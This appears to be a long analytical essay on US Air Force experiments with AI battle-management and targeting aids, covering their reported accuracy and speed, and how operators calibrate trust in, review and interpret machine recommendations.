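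Apart from speed, one benefit was that the tools could suggest options an operator might overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that, when something needed investigating, an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft came to mind automatically. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems, so a tool that suggests them would fill a gap. But an operator without that training would also have difficulty checking the suggestions.

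### An infrared weapon on a cloudy day

Some of the quick plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Such a weapon homes in on heat, which cloud can hide, so the plan could fail even if the aircraft, range and warhead were right.

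Breaking Defense called such errors subtle and noted that they take more expertise to correct. An operator would immediately spot an order to send a tanker to bomb an airfield. To catch the infrared mistake, the operator has to know the weapon's sensor type and the weather over the target, and think to connect the two while other taskings arrive.

The organisers gave two explanations for the errors. General Claude said that two weeks of coding left no time for "all the checks and balances", and that software for real use would take longer to build. Finney, the ShOC-N commander, told DefenseScoop that some decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. If Finney is right, more coding time alone would not have helped. Captain Steven Mohan, another of the battle managers, also saw tools produce inaccurate results or fail to recognise a particular message,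 and concluded that the service should organise its data better. One company team asked the Air Force to release sample data earlier, when it invites proposals.

Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. This implies that more than two-thirds of the bad recommendations had the same cause. That makes them easier for a programmer to fix, but errors with a common cause also tend to occur together, which is worse for an operator in the middle of a fight. The 90 percent figure is a projection, and a fix designed around the failures in one scenario may do less for the next one.

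The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* claims a gain in accuracy in its title, but its text describes the software's accuracy as only "on par with human performance". Neither the department nor Ohlund gave the human error rate, so a reader can't tell whether the people in DASH 2 were right nine times in ten or about half the time. DASH 3 suggests that they may have been right closer to half the time, at least on harder problems.

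### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

In DASH 3 the software had to build whole plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives examples of the problems. Some were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were stranger, such as finding the source of an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a broken-down, drifting Navy vessel.

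People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the judges rated 48 percent of them viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent. Ohlund's description of the software as "up to 90% faster" differs slightly from these times. A 90 percent cut would reduce 19 minutes to just under two minutes, while finishing in under a minute means a cut of about 95 percent.

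Ohlund then volunteered most of the caveats to Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under constant time pressure, with one hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Certifying new software for classified networks could have taken months, so everybody worked with unclassified approximations of the real systems and data.

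Some of this is fair, because crews in a war will be tired, rushed and short of experience with other services' equipment, and a test without those conditions would be less realistic. Ohlund also pointed out that people and software got the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's guidance and spreadsheets on how likely each missile or jammer was to work. Unlike the best tools, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

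But the same result could be an argument for training. If a crew that practised such problems every month reached 80 percent, the Air Force could improve its planning by training crews or by buying software. DASH 3 can't show whether practice would help that much, because it compared the software with crews that were new to the task.

The data were not really equal either. Richards and Arrington also point out that the best tool's developers had cleaned up and translated the briefing material before the tool ran. The "under a minute" excludes that work. The extra time may matter little if the data stay the same for months and the tool runs thousands of times, but in a war the stock of missiles and the list of open airfields change every day. A fairer comparison would have given the crews the cleaned spreadsheets as well. Preparing data was still a problem in July 2026, when Host (2026), in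 *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*, reported that the service was looking for companies to help it tag its data with AI.

Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus". The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, announcing for example that an airfield had closed or that a flight would be late. The organisers call this white carding. It tests whether a crew can cope with bad news, but it tests the software only if somebody enters the news into it and the judges then fail any plan that still uses the closed airfield. The Air Force hasn't published whether both happened.

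Ninety-seven percent is also the best score among seven tools. The Air Force has not published the other six scores, or an average. The top score tends to overstate how good a tool is, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. If all seven tools were equally good, with a true viability of 85 percent, and the judges marked 30 plans from each, there would be a 29 percent chance that at least one tool got 29 or more right, which rounds to 97 percent or better. With hundreds of plans from each tool this effect would be tiny, but the number of plans isn't public. The human figure of 48 percent is for crews in general. The best crew must have scored at least that, and perhaps much more.

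The percentages give a rough minimum for the sample sizes. If they are simple counts, rounded to the nearest whole number, then 97 percent requires at least 29 plans (28 good ones out of 29) and 48 percent at least 21 (10 out of 21). Even with samples that small, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about 83 to 99 percent for the software and from 28 to 68 percent for the people. These ranges don't overlap, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the whole gap. But the intervals assume that each plan is an independent trial, and several plans from one crew for one problem are not independent. The differences in preparation and training are still a bigger concern.

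### What a viable plan may still lack

Richards and Arrington explain viability as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. This test is useful but fairly easy to pass. A rescue plan is viable whether the helicopter reaches the pilot with an hour to spare or a minute. The test also largely leaves out the enemy's response.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", good foundations that people then had to finish. This is consistent with the 97 percent, because a plan can be workable in outline and still need an escort, a better route or a backup tanker. The software's time excludes the minutes people spend adding these, just as it excludes data preparation.

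The Air Force also hasn't said publicly who judged the plans, what checklist they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. An older US Army experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) tested CADET, a program that expanded a commander's sketch of an operation into a detailed plan. They had human staff and the program work on the same five scenarios, then disguised some of the plans by tidying up human ones to look machine-made and adding spelling mistakes to the program's. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans without knowing which came from the program, and no judge saw two plans for the same scenario.

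The program's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4, on a scale where 5 meant typical quality. The grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Some judges strongly disliked the program's longer plans because they assumed that staff officers had wasted time on the detail. If senior officers disagree this much about the same document, a viability score depends partly on who gives it.

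The Army test had its own weakness, because its nine judges graded only four plans each, for a total of 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. With that much variation, the test could easily have missed a real difference of a full point, so "no difference" is too strong a reading. But its disguised plans and random assignment removed a source of bias that the published accounts of DASH don't address. It also tested something closer to a human-machine team, because a retired officer reviewed and lightly edited each of the program's plans before the judges saw it.

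A simulator could replace the judges and measure what happens in the fight, which viability does not. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype that plays out small infantry attacks in a digital copy of a training village and scores the results. Destroying the enemy squad adds 5 points, and losing one's own squad subtracts 5. Each enemy death adds 0.45, and each friendly death subtracts 0.50.

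Scoring by simulator also builds a judgement about which results are better into the points. Ignoring the very small rewards for movement, an attack that kills ten enemy soldiers without loss scores 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. If nine of the ten attackers die as well, it still scores 5, while a squad that holds back and loses nobody scores roughly zero. Few commanders would rank that attack above holding back. Corbett's simulator also leaves out drones, artillery and sending a few soldiers ahead to scout, so a plan that depends on them can't get credit. A sensible next step for DASH would be to use both methods, with judges who don't know the source of each plan and a simulator that plays the enemy.

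### MASH and the July 2026 sprint

MASH gave a first look at the whole sequence, from noticing a problem to a finished plan. Its best-known result is Captain Sochia's estimate that five or six taskings could be done in the time it had taken to do one. Sochia was comparing the work with "a week ago", so practice may explain some of the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was continuing but early trends matched the previous experiments.

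Even so, a five- or six-fold gain is more believable than a 400-fold one, because it covers more of the job. The earlier figures mostly covered one step, while Sochia's hour includes reading the task, checking the options and agreeing on an answer, which software speeds up less than it speeds up the computing. If each tasking now took ten minutes and the software accounted for one of them, making the software instantaneous would only raise the gain from 6-fold to about 6.7-fold, because people would still need the other nine minutes.

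The operators in MASH also evaluated the software, looking for flaws in its reasoning and reporting them to developers sitting directly behind them. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Henley that the volume and quality of submitted plans rose remarkably in the second week. Working this closely with developers is a good way to improve software quickly, but it makes the experiment weaker as a measurement, because operators who have spent a week shaping a tool are no longer neutral judges of it and have also been learning.

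The July 2026 sprint improved the measurement in one respect. Laboratory software assessed the runs as they happened, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to operators and developers straight after each trial. According to Henley, the scenarios also drew on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. This partly addresses the question that viability leaves out. But developers who see instant scores will adjust their tools to raise them, so the final score should come from a scenario that nobody has seen before.

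Henley's account gives no numbers for speed or viability. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, covered the event on September 9 and mainly reported that Air Force and Space Force crews had tested battle management together.

### How the organisers see it

The organisers describe their work more modestly than the headlines do. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then ShOC-N's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, while his team goes in "expecting to unlock new things". Colonel Jonathan Zall told the outlet, "We're not professional scientists", but said they were trying to follow the scientific method. Ohlund said none of the six company tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan.

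This is a reasonable defence of the experiments. Two weeks of coding in front of real battle managers is a cheap way to find out what the software should do, and the Air Force can put what it learns into its requirements before spending heavily. Discovering the missing weather data in DASH 2 was useful for that purpose. The defence is weaker for the published numbers. Finney said the aim was to prove objectively that "the process was better", not that one vendor was better than another. The average tool's performance matters most for that aim, but the figure the Air Force chose to publish from DASH 3 was the best vendor's.

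The public evidence consists of press releases, interviews and news reports. No full technical report with the scenarios, the scoring rules and every team's results appears to be public. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on the operators' workload in DASH 2, but the Department of War's account gives no figures. The Air Force may have good reasons for withholding some of this information, since the companies kept the rights to their software and reporters were asked not to name the companies. It could still publish the seven scores anonymously.

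### Who checks 6,000 options?

In DASH 2, two tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If an operator spent 30 seconds on each solution, one problem would take two and a half hours and all 20 would take 50 hours. The software produced the solutions in one hour. If 70 percent of the solutions were viable, about 90 of the 300 for each problem would not be viable, compared with nine if 97 percent were viable.

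Thirty seconds may be optimistic for anything complicated. In the CADET test, the program ran for less than two minutes, and the retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing each plan. Those plans were for ground forces and were far bigger than most air taskings, but the officer's work still took about nine-tenths of the total time.

The tools in DASH 2 ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the current situation, so an operator could look at the first five in two and a half minutes rather than read all 300. If 70 percent of plans are sound and the errors fall at random, all five will be sound only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), but at least one will be sound 99.8 percent of the time. On those assumptions, a quick check of the short list would nearly always find a usable plan.

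The errors probably aren't random, though. Most of the bad recommendations from the 70 percent tool had a single cause. Suppose a tool has no weather data, and infrared missiles are the cheapest and quickest choice on a clear day. Its top five recommendations might all use infrared missiles and fail under cloud, while the radar-guided missile that would work is ranked 40th. Ranking can even concentrate such mistakes near the top, because a plan that violates a real limit often looks faster or cheaper than one that stays within it, and so scores better.

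The options on a short list can also be nearly identical. Five aircraft, six weapons and ten launch times make 300 combinations, and the top five could be the same aircraft with the same weapon at five different times. An operator may think that the software has compared five different ideas. Grouping near-identical plans and showing the best of each group would help. It would help more if an operator who spotted the cloud could rule out infrared weapons once and have the software rank the remaining plans again, instead of rejecting plans one at a time.

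In September 2025, Major General Luke Cropsey argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping each use of AI narrow, at least at first. With narrow uses, he said, people "can still have a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, and can check the results against it. This works for a single match between a missile and a target, but checking gets harder as the Air Force joins the tools together, because a finished plan from three programs contains many more choices than an experienced battle manager can check by intuition.

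## When should an operator trust a machine's recommendation?

An operator should rely on a recommendation to the extent that the machine is reliable in that situation, and should overrule it only when the alternative is likely to be better. Under plausible assumptions, human review improves the plans of a mediocre tool but worsens those of a very good one, at least if the plans are judged only on viability.

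The engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of calibrated trust in 2004. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, and too little leads to under-reliance. Lee and See used the term resolution for how closely trust follows changes in reliability. Suppose a tool is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 20 percent of the time under cloud, and four days in five are clear. An operator who always trusts it at 80 percent matches its average reliability, but trusts it too little on clear days and far too much on cloudy ones.

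Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make an operator act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is better.

### Rising trust at Nellis

Trust rose during DASH 3, the experiment in which software built whole plans. Henley reports that scepticism was common at the start. Lieutenant Nguyen had doubted that software could help with something so "difficult and nuanced", but came to trust it to produce first drafts, and described some outputs as "80% solutions".

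Nguyen's trust in the software sounds healthy, because Nguyen relied on it to start a plan and expected a person to finish it. The developers were also fixing the tools during the two weeks, so some increase in trust was probably justified. But an operator who had stopped checking the plans would also have reported growing trust. The Air Force has not published how often operators accepted sound plans or how often they accepted bad ones, and both numbers are needed to tell the difference.

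Operators learn slowly how a good tool fails because they rarely see it fail. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable, an operator who looks at 20 plans has a 54 percent chance of seeing only viable ones. The operator would need to see about 100 viable plans in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 percent, and even then only under similar conditions. Ohlund told Henley that his team observed no hallucinations, or made-up outputs, in DASH 3. This is encouraging, but two weeks in one simulator can't rule out a rare fault.

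### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They received no reply to an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, so they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

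A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles found anywhere in the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

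On April 2 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for operators to have more involvement and control.

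With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a tiny error rate can make an alarm unreliable. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognised every real missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights and nine real missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so roughly 30 percent of its alarms would be wrong. A crew told, correctly, that the software classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly could easily conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real. The crew needs to know how often an alarm is right, which depends on how many real missiles the enemy is firing.

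*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in a decision aid started it, and an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it worse. That seems fairer than blaming the crews for trusting the machine too much, because they did what the Army had taught them and had almost no other information.

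Operators can trust a machine too little, as the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Navy's own inquiry suggests a slightly different account, in which the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending, but here too the crew would have done better to believe the computer.

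### How people respond to bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft. They had ten or seven seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of the experimental conditions.

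People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 percent among people with a little more background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge corrects this.

The conclusion is plausible, but the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The curve therefore measures all reliance on the advice, only some of which was excessive.

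The 2026 study came closer to measuring automation bias itself. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

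The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, as an operator does when reading a company's brochure.

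The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias, but this figure is probably inflated. The study counts advice as followed only if a person switched to it, and its totals appear to include trials in which the person had already given the advised answer. A cadet who answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would apparently count as having rejected the advice. The 516 trials in the analysis fit this reading, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524. The advice would have contradicted the cadet in only about half of those.

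The study also cannot show that West Point's training caused the cadets' lower error rate. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice compared with the public's 52 percent. None of them was a working battle manager with several other tasks waiting.

Better software may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If that holds for battle management, improving a tool could make its operator less able to catch the mistakes that remain.

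### Do teams beat people or machines working alone?

Teams of people and AI usually beat people working alone, but on average they do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tests with different scoring systems, it expressed differences in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. The teams scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the person and the machine.

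The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the teams beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Two tests from one of the experiments illustrate this, both using an AI with 73 percent accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
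| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The people in DASH 3, who did far worse than the best tool, look more like the people who judged hotel reviews. But the problems in DASH 3 were unfamiliar to them, and a crew working on air operations it knows well may be more like the people who were good at identifying birds.

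Team performance also depended on the type of task. It fell when people chose from a fixed set of options and rose when they created something open-ended, although the gain was too uncertain to count as established. This gives some support to Nguyen's way of working, because finishing a rough plan is closer to creation than picking from a ranked list is.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate the latest language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update with 1,955 results, found much the same pattern. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

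*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, raised people's scores by 16 percentage points on average, and working with the stronger GPT-4o raised them by 24. People paired with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone, though both models are old by now and the same people might add less to a current one. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so those gains must have come from something other than copying its answers. A battle manager who can only accept or reject a plan has less chance to contribute in this way.

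### When review makes plans worse

A simple model shows why the benefit of review depends on how good the tool is. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's plan is viable. The operator wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good plans and catches a share *d* of the bad ones. In both cases the operator substitutes another plan, which is viable with probability *h*. After review, the probability of a viable plan is:

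*p* − *pf*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*dh*

Review helps when the gain from replacing bad plans with ones that work, (1 − *p*)*dh*, is greater than the loss from replacing good plans with ones that fail, *pf*(1 − *h*).

For illustration, take an operator who wrongly rejects 10 percent of good plans, catches half of the bad ones, and replaces them with plans that are viable 48 percent of the time, as the human plans were in DASH 3. The first two numbers are invented. For every 1,000 plans, the results are:

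| Viable before review | Good plans lost | Bad plans repaired | Viable after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 36 | 72 | 736 |
| 820 | 43 | 43 | about 820 |
| 970 | 50 | 7 | 927 |

Operator review raises the accuracy of a tool that is right 70 percent of the time to about 74 percent, but it lowers the accuracy of a 97 percent tool to about 93 percent. The break-even point is a tool accuracy of about 82 percent. In 1,000 plans, the 97 percent tool produces only 30 bad ones for the operator to catch and 970 good ones that the operator might reject by mistake. Review would improve this tool's results only if the operator wrongly rejected fewer than about one in 70 good plans.

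Review can raise the share of viable plans if the operator replaces a rejected plan with the software's next suggestion instead of writing a new one. If that suggestion is also viable 97 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those in the first plan, review raises viability from 97 to about 98 percent. If both suggestions fail for the same reason, such as missing weather data, the operator gains nothing by taking the second one.

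Selective review can also help. Suppose a tool's plans are viable 97 percent of the time on clear days and 40 percent of the time under cloud, and one day in five is cloudy. Without review, 85.6 percent of the plans are viable overall. If the same operator reviews everything and replaces rejected plans by hand, the figure falls to 84.6 percent. Reviewing only on cloudy days raises it to 88.1 percent. This gain is the practical value of what Lee and See called resolution, and it requires somebody to know that cloud makes the tool less reliable.

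### Costs, law and responsibility

The model treats every failed plan as equally bad, but a strike on an ambulance is far worse than a tanker that arrives late. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how serious the failures are, as well as how many there are. In the 97 percent case, review causes about 43 more failures per 1,000 plans. If three of the 30 bad plans would have killed civilians, and review stopped all three, many commanders would gladly accept the 43 additional failures. A commander with little time to rescue pilots might not, if each of those failures left someone in the sea.

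A viable plan can still be unlawful. A plan to bomb a bridge full of refugees may have enough fuel, the right weapon and perfect timing. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A targeting system whose safeguards make it hold fire when civilians are near may strike less reliably, but it would deserve more moral trust, and a single trust score would hide that difference.

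Finally, someone has to be accountable for the decision. An operator who approves plans without reading them may get better average results than one who checks them, but can't explain why a particular attack was necessary. The operator could instead leave fuel and timing to a well-tested tool, but always check what the target is, who is nearby and whether the rules allow the attack. That would reduce unnecessary replanning while keeping the legal check.

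### Ways to keep trust in line with reliability

Training on known failures is the most direct remedy. The Patriot crews needed practice with false alarms, and battle managers could practise with plans that use an infrared weapon under cloud or a closed airfield. The trainer would mix these with sound plans so that crews don't just learn to reject more. Each crew's scores would give real values for *f* and *d*. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) reports on a study by the research organisation RAND, which recommends short certificates that airmen can build up. These could help if they cover the particular tools an airman will use, because a general course on AI would not teach a battle manager that one company's software ignores weather.

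Measuring reliance matters because people's reports of trust can be misleading. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) notes that people interpret words in trust questionnaires differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. It proposes estimating trust during a mission from behaviour, such as where people look or how closely their movements match a robot's. Movement reveals little about an operator sitting at a console, but the software can easily record how long the operator looked at a plan, what they changed, and whether the plan was sound. An operator who approves good and bad plans alike in two seconds probably isn't checking them.

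Webb and Hunt also want a team to adjust a machine's independence as trust and circumstances change. They use the term "satisficing" trust for trust that is kept good enough for the task. A team can raise trust, lower it when the machine is a poor match for the job, or give a person more control so that less trust is needed. They want the team to agree in advance on the conditions for each change. This approach would suit a tool that works well in clear weather but poorly under cloud, although their own work concerns search-and-rescue robots.

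The danger is that control may return to people when they are busiest. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an hour of planning for a cyber and air attack on air defences in a coastal city. Its equations increase the AI's authority as trust and shared awareness grow, and reduce it as the environment becomes more uncertain. The arrangement worked for the first 30 minutes. Then trust collapsed faster than oversight could adjust, the AI's authority dropped sharply, and the expected military advantage turned negative. The simulation included no real people, and the result follows from the equations and starting values. Whether people can take over a half-finished plan when the software's authority suddenly falls is worth testing with a crew.

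Wood proposes treating operators like dog handlers. A handler can't see inside a dog's mind, but learns from long experience with the dog what it does well and when something is wrong. The handler also decides when to let it off the leash and remains responsible for what happens. Wood means the comparison as a starting point and accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways.

The comparison with a dog handler is useful as an account of responsibility but less convincing as a way to build trust. Webb and Hunt warn that a person who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, has a false picture of how it works. A dog also stays the same from day to day, whereas the Air Force can replace one company's program with another's behind the same screen, so an operator's feel for a tool may be out of date overnight. If the service wants operators to act as handlers, it should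 tell them about every update and give them time with the new version before they rely on it in a fight.

### The Air Force's argument over permission

In July 2026, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He also said that month that simulations and exercises would be the key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, the Air Force's new semi-autonomous drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). These two positions are compatible if the exercises are hard enough that operators see the drones fail. Exercises designed to reassure operators would raise their trust without teaching them when to withhold it.

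Cropsey, by then a lieutenant general, described the goal as "high trust human machine teams" in *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, a panel transcript from the Air & Space Forces Association. High trust is a poor goal by itself because some tools don't deserve it. Cropsey had earlier given Air & Space Forces Magazine a more careful version, describing a "sweet point" between the complexity of the problem, people's ability to connect inputs with outputs, and the trust they have or lack. Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, wants to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management because modern systems are getting harder to explain, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

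Companies that sell defences against drones want to reduce human involvement further. At a September conference, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Epirus, described a future in which people start the loop and then step outside it. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quotes him on the need for trust when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. Hiatt has a product to sell, but he is right that time is short. If nobody can review a recommendation in three seconds, the commander has to decide beforehand whether the crew may act on it without review.

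Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions may be the most useful of these for a battle manager because they can be specific. A commander might let crews accept a refuelling plan without review if the weather data are less than an hour old and the tool has passed tests in similar conditions. The commander could also require a full check of any plan that uses a weapon, and withdraw the refuelling permission when the vendor updates the tool's software.

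## How can an operator tell what a machine's output means?

To interpret a recommendation, an operator needs to know what the software calculated, which data it used and what it left out. Most displays show the recommendation more clearly than any of this information. In experiments, showing people more of how the software reached its advice usually helped them accept good advice, but it did much less to help them reject bad advice.

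### Ranks, scores, routes and reasons

A ranked list gives the order of the options but not the gaps between them. Three plans with a 95, 60 and 20 percent chance of success appear as first, second and third, and so do three plans with a 32, 31 and 30 percent chance. An operator has good reason to take the plan with a 95 percent chance. In the second list, the chances are so close that one fact missing from the data could change the order, and since even the best plan has only a 32 percent chance, it may be better to look for a fourth.

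A score shows the gaps, but people can easily mistake it for a probability. In the earlier rescue example, the score of 0.72 was a weighted sum, not a 72 percent chance of saving the pilot. A weighted sum can also hide a fatal weakness. Suppose speed and safety each have a weight of 0.4 and fuel has a weight of 0.2. A plan with perfect speed and safety but no fuel for the flight home scores 0.8, which beats a plan that scores 0.75 on all three. Good software would reject the first plan for lack of fuel before scoring it, and operators need to know whether their software does this.

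Some designs include probabilities. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) recommends showing commanders each plan's probability of success, expected damage and reliability. It also recommends that the display explain how the software derived each result and in which phase of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage. The proposed system gets its predictions from a simulated war game, so an 80 percent probability of success might mean that the plan won 80 of 100 simulated fights. If the simulated enemy never jams radios, the figure doesn't account for the risk of jamming.

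A route on a map looks exact, and an operator can quickly see where it bends around a known missile battery. But a straight stretch could mean either that there are no threats there or that nobody has looked for two days. Shading the map by the age of its data would show the difference.

Written reasons may not fill these gaps. DefenseScoop reported that the reasons that often came with the rankings in DASH 2 made battle managers more confident in their decisions. That is useful only if confidence rises more for good recommendations than for bad ones. The DASH 2 plan that used an infrared weapon under cloud could have come with the reason "in range, available now, lowest cost". All of that could be true, and the operator still wouldn't learn that the software had no weather data.

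### What the software is doing, why, and what it expects

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a three-level model of what a display should show. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The examples below use a hypothetical tool that sends a tanker aircraft to refuel four fighters.

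| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's current state, goals and proposed actions | Send Tanker 2 to the northern refuelling area at 14:10 |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it considered | Tanker 2 is the nearest with enough fuel; the search covered only American tankers |
| 3 | The expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The fighters arrive with 20 minutes of fuel left, or 10 if the headwind is strong |

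The levels can be used separately. An operator with only a few seconds may need just levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected result. Each added level gives the operator more to read, so the model's developers recommend simple, combined graphics.

Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust, so a good display may lower an operator's trust in an unreliable tool. The display should help operators accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

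### Experiments with more and less detail

In an early test of the model, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several uncrewed vehicles with software that offered a first and a second choice of plan. In three of the eight missions, the software's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. People performed better as the display moved from level 1 to all three levels, and their workload and response time didn't increase. A 2018 review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, adds that people got better at both following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It also describes a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, in which people again performed best with the fullest display but took longer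 to respond.

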